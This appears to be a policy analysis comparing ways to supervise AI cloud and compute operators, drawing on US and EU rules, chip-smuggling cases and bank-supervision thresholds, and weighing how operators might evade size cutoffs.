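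In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made all US cloud infrastructure providers, regardless of size, verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own them. Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good program for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. The exemption would have depended on conduct rather than size, much as US bank rules reserve the longer examination cycle for well-managed banks. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later.

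California's SB 1047 would have applied to operators of clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second, the same cutoff as in Biden's order. Before a customer used enough computing to train a very large model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and ask what the computing was for. The operator would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, the state's later law on frontier AI, imposes duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

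The two US approaches have different weaknesses. A high cutoff lets customers avoid questions by going to a smaller provider, while having no cutoff means that even a reseller with five employees has to investigate who owns foreign companies, which it may do badly. A basic identity check for everyone, with deeper checks on customers who rent a lot, would reduce both problems.

### A treaty that would count 16 chips

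The lowest cutoff comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which countries would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-chip servers, which together cost roughly half a million dollars. No government has adopted the draft.

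The cutoff makes sense only alongside the treaty's limits on training runs, which would ban those above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about five years to perform $10^{24}$. So a cluster just below the cutoff could do a run that needed approval, but could not finish a banned run in any useful time.

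Monitoring at this level would cover universities, small companies and some wealthy hobbyists as well as cloud operators. If the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 were all in clusters of 1,000, there would be 20,000 clusters to monitor. The drafters would reduce the work by moving chips into fewer, larger facilities. That is a sensible way to make monitoring practical, but it would mean reorganizing the industry, whereas bank supervisors mostly accept the banking industry's existing structure.

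### NIS2 checks large cloud providers in advance

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers cloud and data-center companies along with power companies, hospitals and many others. It divides cloud providers by ordinary measures of company size:

- A provider with fewer than 50 staff is usually outside the law if its yearly revenue or its total assets are no more than €10 million.
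- A medium-sized provider is an "important" entity.
- A provider is an "essential" entity if it has at least 250 staff, or if it has both more than €50 million in revenue and more than €43 million in assets.

Important and essential entities have broadly the same duties. They must manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Officials supervise essential entities more closely. They can inspect an essential entity, order regular security audits and make random checks even when there is no sign of trouble, but they act on an important entity only when they have some evidence that it is breaking the rules. The maximum fine is also higher for essential entities, at €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, compared with €7 million or 1.4%.

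NIS2 is the clearest existing case in which a cloud company's size changes how closely officials watch it while the written rules stay almost the same. Unlike bank supervision, NIS2 does not require officials to inspect any company every year or two, so an important entity that hides its problems well might never see an inspector.

CoreWeave's recent revenue was roughly $9 million a year per active megawatt. At that rate, and at $1.15 to the euro, an operator would reach €50 million in revenue with about 6 MW, or some 4,500 H100s, and €10 million with about 900 H100s. Any significant neocloud would therefore be an essential entity even with a tiny staff, while the law would not cover many GPU resellers.

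Under NIS2, governments can include a small company despite its size if, for example, it is the only provider of a service that the country depends on. The law has no similar provision for a small company that stores something especially valuable to thieves, such as a leading developer's model weights. It also covers the security of the service but little of what customers do with it, so a reseller could pass a NIS2 audit while renting chips to a criminal group.

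EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but most were late. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new category, with lighter treatment, for companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. Like the US bank thresholds, the size cutoff is likely to rise.

### DORA names the critical providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the EU's financial sector since January 2025. It lets the three EU financial supervisory agencies designate technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. The agencies consider how much a provider's failure would harm financial services, how important its financial customers are, how much those customers rely on it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it.

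Like the US score for global systemically important banks, this test looks at how much others depend on a company. The supervisors got much of their information from the company's customers, because banks and insurers had to submit registers of their technology contracts. A compute supervisor could also ask AI developers which operators they use. Their answers might identify a small operator that stores important models, even if it has not yet reported anything itself.

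The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which are all the hyperscalers except Meta. It also includes two major data-center landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty's European business Interxion, and companies such as IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. No neocloud is on it, which is unsurprising because banks run their payments and accounts on general-purpose clouds and neoclouds mostly serve AI developers.

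One of the three agencies leads the oversight of each critical provider, with an examination team that includes staff from national authorities. The arrangement is similar to the ECB's Joint Supervisory Teams. The lead agency can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. Providers pay for this oversight through fees. If a provider does not cooperate with an investigation, the agency can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months.

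The agencies cannot order the provider to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. That threat is hard to carry out against a company that thousands of banks depend on, so the method may be weakest with the largest firms. It might work better on a neocloud with a few big customers who could move elsewhere.

A provider not on the list can also ask to join it, much as a small European bank can turn down simpler rules.

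### Shell companies, subsidiaries and small clouds

The best-established cases of evasion come from court records. In October 2025, Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. The US Justice Department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

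Other cases rest on allegations. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people over exports by ALX Solutions, a California company founded soon after the first chip controls in 2022. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Two of them ran a local cloud company.

According to Stan, US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved this in court, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

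Much of the argument about foreign subsidiaries has been over what the rules meant. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The bureau restated this on May 31, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) presented the statement as the end of a loophole. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) considered it more of a clarification. If they are right, exporters misread the rule or officials did not enforce it. The claim that hundreds of thousands of servers went to such subsidiaries comes from one unnamed source.

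Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, that would be around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

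Part of their evidence is that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending there. Some of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues reply that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical only of AI servers. The prices are good evidence that many AI servers reached China, but they do not show which shipments broke the law. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

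### How much of the risk is at small firms?

The Texas and California companies were tiny compared with any neocloud, and a supervisor that counted only installed chips would probably have missed them. A company that buys 500 H100s every month and ships each batch abroad after two weeks would hold 250 chips on average but handle 6,000 in a year. A supervisor could spot the problem much more easily from the company's purchases than from its size.

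Megaspeed's $12 billion, by contrast, would pay for more than 200 MW of computing at CoreWeave's ratio of about $51 million in assets per active megawatt. A little-known company can therefore be big enough for a cutoff of tens of megawatts to cover it. Alleged diversion can involve large suppliers too. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, one of the biggest makers of AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers to China, but did not charge the company.

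The cases also cannot show that small firms are riskier on average. Prosecutors may find it easier to build a case against a two-person company than against a large one with good lawyers, and nobody knows how many small operators there are. A few dozen bad firms would be a large share of 100 resellers but a small share of 5,000.

The small companies in these cases tend to share warning signs that are more useful than their size. Several were new, and their orders were large for companies with so little history. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 resellers pass on chips illegally, and that 80% of those 20 show such warning signs, compared with 10% of the honest ones. A supervisor who visited resellers at random would find one offender in every 50 visits. Visiting only the 114 with warning signs would turn up one in about every seven. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a supervisor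 with few examiners could cover small firms without regularly visiting all of them.

The visits also require staff, and Grunewald and Fist found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. With so few staff abroad, the bureau has to rely heavily on what sellers and buyers tell it, and most of these cases center on false statements about the final user.

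## Four ways to draw the lines, tried on the same operators

A government that wanted to supervise compute operators could set a single cutoff, sort operators into tiers, score each operator on several indicators, or register almost every firm and then decide how closely to watch each one based on its risk. Bank supervision has a version of each approach. No government is known to have proposed any of them for compute operators, so the cutoffs here are illustrative and the results are inferences.

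The same four operators will serve for every design, at their size at the end of 2025:

- Google, the hyperscaler, with about 5 million H100-equivalents;
- CoreWeave, with 850 MW of active power, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents;
- an imaginary neocloud with 170 MW, or about 155,000;
- an imaginary reseller with 2,000 H100s.

In every design, a firm with at least 100 H100-equivalents has to register and report its owners, its sites and its chips. "Registration only" means that officials hold this information but do not routinely examine the firm.

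### One bright line

In the simplest design, an operator with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents gets a standing team of supervisors, and a smaller one only registers. Everyone can see which side of the line a firm is on, and supervisors have less work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty, recommends first excluding as much computing as possible that could not support a large training run. This lowers the cost of checking and spares people who are very unlikely to add to the risk. By that reasoning, 100,000 is too high, because an operator just below it could host three large training runs at once, each using 32,500 chips and 45 MW.

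The main objection is that so much changes at a single point. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, argues that firms near a line spend money on lawyers and restructuring they could have spent on better products. Lobbyists fight over where the line goes. A fixed line also takes in more firms over time. About 78 banks were above the $10 billion threshold for federal consumer supervision when Congress created it in 2010, and about 130 are now. Roughly 24 of the additional banks would still be below the threshold if it had risen with inflation.

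The jump in this design would be larger than any in US banking, because an operator would go from no examinations to a standing team.

Kress and Turk (2020), in *Too Many to Fail*, worry more about the firms below the line. They argue that the better a rule works on large banks, the more profitable it becomes to take the same risks at small ones. They cite a study finding that risky small-business lending moved from large banks to community banks after the large ones became subject to stress tests. They also cite a Bank Policy Institute estimate that about a fifth of banks with less than $10 billion in assets would have failed the 2018 tests. The institute represents large banks, so it may have meant to show that the tests were too harsh.

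Both sides cite evidence that banks bunch below thresholds. ICLE concludes that governments should repeal badly designed thresholds and regularly update the rest. Kress and Turk want Congress to reverse the 2018 loosening, and they want supervisors to look harder at banks approaching $10 billion and stress-test small banks as a group. The two sides disagree about whether banks above the line are treated too strictly or banks below it too leniently. For AI clouds, Kress and Turk's worry about lenient treatment is probably more serious, because a customer with something to hide can choose an operator below the line.

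### Stepped categories

Using several tiers would make each jump in supervision smaller. Section 5365 of title 12 of the U.S. Code already requires the Federal Reserve to try to ensure that small changes in a bank's size or risk do not cause "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the standards the bank must meet.

Suppose periodic examination begins at 25,000 H100-equivalents, a little below what the large training run needs, and continuous supervision begins at 500,000. The neocloud then gets an examination every year or so instead of a standing team, which seems about right for a company a fifth of CoreWeave's size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article about the computing used to train models, also suggests several thresholds with different duties, and would use a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It warns that a low threshold burdens regulators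 as well as companies. Only two models had used more than $10^{23}$ operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the article. The number of operators above a low threshold could grow in the same way.

The main objection is that the steps still measure only size, so a reseller that stored a leading developer's model weights would stay in the bottom category. The risk indicators in the US bank rules partly address this problem. Some commenters complained that one high indicator could move a bank into Category II or III without it ever having been in Category IV. In the Federal Register's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019), the agencies replied that each indicator represents a different kind of risk, so one high indicator justifies stricter rules. They set the threshold for the indicators at $75 billion because that is 30%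 to 75% of total assets for a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

Those indicators apply only above a size floor, however, so a compute version that began at 25,000 chips would still miss the reseller.

### A score or an official designation

A score combines several indicators into one number. For compute operators, it might average four shares of a world total:

$$S = 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{x_k}{X_k}$$

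where $x_k$ is the operator's own figure for indicator $k$ and $X_k$ is the world total. In the table, only the first row is based on estimates. The others are invented, and assume that leading developers have 20 contracts with operators to store their model weights.

| Indicator | Google | CoreWeave | Neocloud | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 25% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Capacity rented to others | 20% | 8% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
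| Contracts to store leading developers' weights | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Essential services that depend on the operator | 30% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Score | 2,500 | 600 | 70 | under 1 |

If periodic examination begins at 40 points and continuous supervision at 400, scoring gives the same results as stepped categories. Scoring has an advantage when a small firm takes on something important. If the reseller won one of the 20 storage contracts, its score would rise to about 126 and it would get periodic examinations.

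But it would need four of the contracts to get a standing team, because its low figures on the other indicators pull down the average. The US agencies rejected a weighted average for Categories II to IV because a high level of one indicator can be dangerous by itself. They had asked for comments on using the GSIB score for all the categories, and most commenters preferred separate indicators, which they considered simpler and more transparent.

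Officials could also designate operators one at a time. Under 12 U.S.C. § 5323, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US financial regulators, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The company can ask for a hearing and has 30 days to sue after a final decision, but the court considers only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. ICLE asks why regulators who can judge nonbank companies on several factors need asset thresholds for banks.

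Designation can cover an important firm that a formula would miss. But it is slow, and a council of senior officials could not vote on thousands of resellers, so it would suit a handful of large or unusual operators.

In banking, using a more precise test than size no longer changes the result much. Marsh compared the usual $10 billion definition of a community bank with an FDIC definition that also considers what a bank does and where. The two differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s but by 204 in recent data. A more precise test would probably matter more for compute operators, because their size is a poorer guide to the harm they could allow.

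### A low floor, then risk

The last design uses size only to decide who must register. Officials then look for five signs of risk:

- the operator could host a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days;
- it stores a leading developer's model weights;
- essential services depend on it;
- it has failed a check on its security or its customers;
- it changed owners or more than doubled in size in the past year.

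An operator with one sign gets periodic examination, and an operator with two or more gets continuous supervision. Google has the first three signs. CoreWeave has the first and presumably the second. It also has the last, because its active power more than doubled in 2025. The neocloud has only the first, and the reseller has none. If the reseller changed owners and then began storing a leading developer's weights, it would get continuous supervision despite its size.

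Research on other financial firms supports including a change of owner. Kress and Turk cite evidence that soon after private equity firms invested in insurers, the insurers moved into riskier bonds, and that banks also became riskier after such investments.

The best argument for this design is that bank supervisors' time records suggest supervisors prevent more trouble when they consider risk as well as size. The design also partly addresses both sides of the bank debate, in which ICLE wants supervision to follow risk and Kress and Turk want more attention for small firms.

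However, this approach depends on officials knowing which firms have the signs, and they would get much of that information from the firms themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that existing rules with compute thresholds have no independent technical way to check what companies report. Officials would also have to find unregistered firms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with a 16-chip cutoff, says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. To find a 2,000-chip reseller, officials would need sales records, interviews with technicians and similar evidence.

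Continuous supervision would also have to mean something different at a small firm. A Federal Reserve-style team of about 20 people would be far too large for a reseller with 20 employees. One official who checked the reseller's customer list and security every month might be enough.

### What happens when the cutoffs move

The table compares the results, and shows what changes if a government halves or doubles the cutoffs.

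| Design | Google | CoreWeave | Neocloud | Reseller | Cutoffs halved | Cutoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright line | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Registration only | No change | Neocloud: registration only |
| Stepped categories | Continuous | Continuous | Periodic | Registration only | No change | CoreWeave: periodic |
| Score | Continuous | Continuous | Periodic | Registration only | No change | CoreWeave: periodic; neocloud: registration only |
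| Low floor, then risk | Continuous | Continuous | Periodic | Registration only | Neocloud: continuous | Google and CoreWeave: periodic; neocloud: registration only |

The last row varies the number of risk signs required. One sign can't be halved, so halving lowers only the test for continuous supervision, from two signs to one. Halving or doubling the 100-chip floor would not affect any of the four operators, but it could add or remove many small firms.

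The choice of design mainly affects the neocloud and does not change how the largest and smallest operators are supervised. Doubling the cutoff takes the neocloud from a standing team to no examinations under a single line, but leaves its treatment unchanged under stepped categories. This is a good reason to prefer steps when nobody is sure where a cutoff belongs.

The results look more stable than they would be in practice, because each operator here is about five or more times as large as the next. Many other operators would fall between them in size. Growth can also quickly undo the effect of moving a step. Doubling the upper step to 1 million H100-equivalents would have put CoreWeave below it at the end of 2025, but by September 2026 CoreWeave had about 1.5 million and would have been back above it.

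### How an operator could stay below a cutoff

Suppose the neocloud wants lighter treatment, and the law counts only the chips that each company owns and has switched on.

| What happens | One bright line | Stepped categories | Score | Low floor, then risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neocloud splits its chips between two affiliates | Registration only | Periodic | Registration only | Periodic |
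| It leases 60,000 of its chips, puts them in a joint venture or leaves them off | Registration only | Periodic | Periodic | Periodic |
| A customer splits a large training run among 17 resellers | Registration only | Registration only | Registration only | Registration only |

The single line is the easiest to avoid. The stepped and risk-based designs resist avoidance well here, partly because the neocloud is so far above their lower cutoffs. But an operator with 40,000 chips could escape examination under either design by splitting in two. Bank law has rules against most of these avoidance methods, though some would need changes before they worked for chips and power.

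**Splitting capacity among affiliates.** The 2019 bank rule prevents this by measuring size and risk at the group's top company. The regulations also require a foreign bank to add up its US subsidiaries and branches. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or has a controlling influence over how the other is run.

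This would work well for compute operators. Once officials know who owns the affiliates, they can add up their chips or megawatts and count the two halves of the neocloud as one operator again. It would not work if the owners hid behind shell companies, as some people in the chip-smuggling cases allegedly did.

**Leasing instead of owning.** In bank law, too, control doesn't depend only on formal ownership. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), the Federal Reserve presumes that one company controls another if it has a contract to direct the other's management, holds a third of the other's equity or includes the other in its consolidated accounts. The company can try to prove otherwise.

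These tests depend on who controls a company. If the neocloud sells 60,000 chips to a finance company it doesn't control and leases them back, the bank test would not count the chips. A compute rule would have to assign chips to whoever controls the machines. It would have to assign power use the same way, because the electricity bill may go to a landlord.

**Joint ventures.** Here the bank rule would work almost as written. The smaller a company's share of the votes, the stronger its business ties must be before the Federal Reserve presumes control:

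| Share of votes | Business ties, as a share of the other company's revenue or expenses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 15% | 2% |

If the neocloud kept 15% of the votes in a joint venture and rented all of its chips, officials would presume that it controlled the venture. Even after selling down its stake, a company that controlled another in the past two years generally remains in control if it still has 15% of the votes, unless an unrelated owner holds a majority.

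A supervisor would also have to decide how much of a joint venture to count toward each owner's total. Suppose two operators have 60,000 chips each and share a venture with 70,000. If each counts half of the venture, both have 95,000 and stay below a 100,000-chip line. If each counts all of it, both have 130,000. Counting all of it prevents operators from using joint ventures to stay below the line, but the supervisor would need to calculate the industry total separately to avoid counting the venture twice.

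**Delaying activation.** An operator could keep chips in storage, or delay connecting a building to the grid, until after a reporting date. Bank law offers only a partial remedy. Section 5363 of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires a bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets to notify the Federal Reserve before it buys voting shares in certain financial companies with at least $10 billion in assets. The requirement does not apply when a bank grows without such a purchase.

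Advance notice could do more for AI clouds, because a data center takes months to build and officials can check its power contracts. A supervisor could require notice when an operator signs a contract that would take it over a cutoff, and count chips from the day they arrive. Even without these rules, leaving chips idle for long would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 60,000 chips cost $1.8 billion, and if they last five years, the operator loses about $30 million for every month they sit idle. A delay of a few weeks is more plausible, and a supervisor could address it by using the highest monthly figure in each quarter.

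Delays built into the rules themselves may matter more. Under the US federal regulations published in the eCFR, a bank that changes category has until the start of the second quarter afterward to meet many of its new requirements. Under the *Applicability* section on risk committees, a bank that reaches $50 billion has until the start of the ninth quarter afterward to comply. By then, an operator that doubled in size every year would be at least four times the cutoff.

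Bank law also delays a firm's release from stricter supervision after it shrinks, through the four-quarter exit test in eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations*. The same test would work for cutoffs based on either chips or power. An operator that switched off a building to get under a cutoff would lose a year of income from it before its supervision eased. The test would also keep supervisors at a failing operator while its lenders were selling the chips.

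**Renting from a firm in a lower tier.** Customers can avoid stricter supervision by using smaller firms. ICLE describes how financial technology companies that offer accounts through partner banks keep deposits at one bank until it nears $10 billion, then look for another. An AI developer could similarly rent 2,000 chips from each of 17 resellers, enough for the 32,500-chip run if the connections between sites were adequate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that training across many small clusters is increasingly successful, which makes inspections less effective. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help.

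The closest answer in bank law is the Federal Reserve's power to hold a firm to a stricter standard. Under section 5365, it can do so for a bank with at least $100 billion in assets if it finds this appropriate for financial stability or for the bank's own safety. Under section 1310.12 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can also place a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision to prevent evasion of the law.

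A compute supervisor would need such a power without the size floor. Even then, the supervisor would have no reason to use it on any of the 17 resellers, because each reseller would see only an ordinary customer with 2,000 chips. Operators would have to report their larger customers, and those customers' owners, so that the supervisor could add up what each one rents across operators. The US remote access rule of November 2026 already uses the amount of computing supplied to certain customers as its cutoff. Extending that idea to all large customers is an inference, and it would help every design more than lowering the size cutoff would.

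### The case against supervising operators at all

Some of the best arguments against the bank model apply to every design. Governments supervise banks partly because they insure deposits and may have to rescue a large bank. They have made no such promise to AI cloud customers. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the losses would fall mainly on its shareholders and lenders.

ICLE argues more broadly, about consumer protection at banks, that a government should explain what supervision adds to ordinary enforcement, since most industries have to obey the law without regular visits from examiners. It finds little evidence that supervision adds much in consumer finance. By the same reasoning, a government could write security and customer-verification rules for compute operators and punish violations without ever sending examiners.

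The hardware may also be the wrong thing to watch, because a supervisor could examine every large operator and miss dangerous work done with small models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that small, specialized models can be dangerous. When researchers reversed the purpose of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

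Confidentiality is another concern. Heim and colleagues support legal duties for compute providers, but call balancing privacy against risk reduction a critical challenge. Examiners who moved between operators would learn how each protects its most valuable customers, which would make the supervisor a target for spies.

Supervision is easiest to justify for harms that ordinary enforcement handles badly, and hardest to justify for an operator's finances or the general quality of its service. Ordinary enforcement works when someone notices the harm and a court can put it right. If an operator breaks a service contract, for example, its customer will notice and can sue. But a thief who copies model weights may leave no sign, and no court can make every copy disappear. If a customer uses rented chips to prepare a serious attack, a penalty for the operator would come too late to prevent it.

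A government could also supervise AI developers instead of operators. Developers know far more about what their models can do, and there are fewer leading developers than operators. But officials would still need someone to check the machines that run the developers' models, and they would learn little about customers who never admitted to developing AI.
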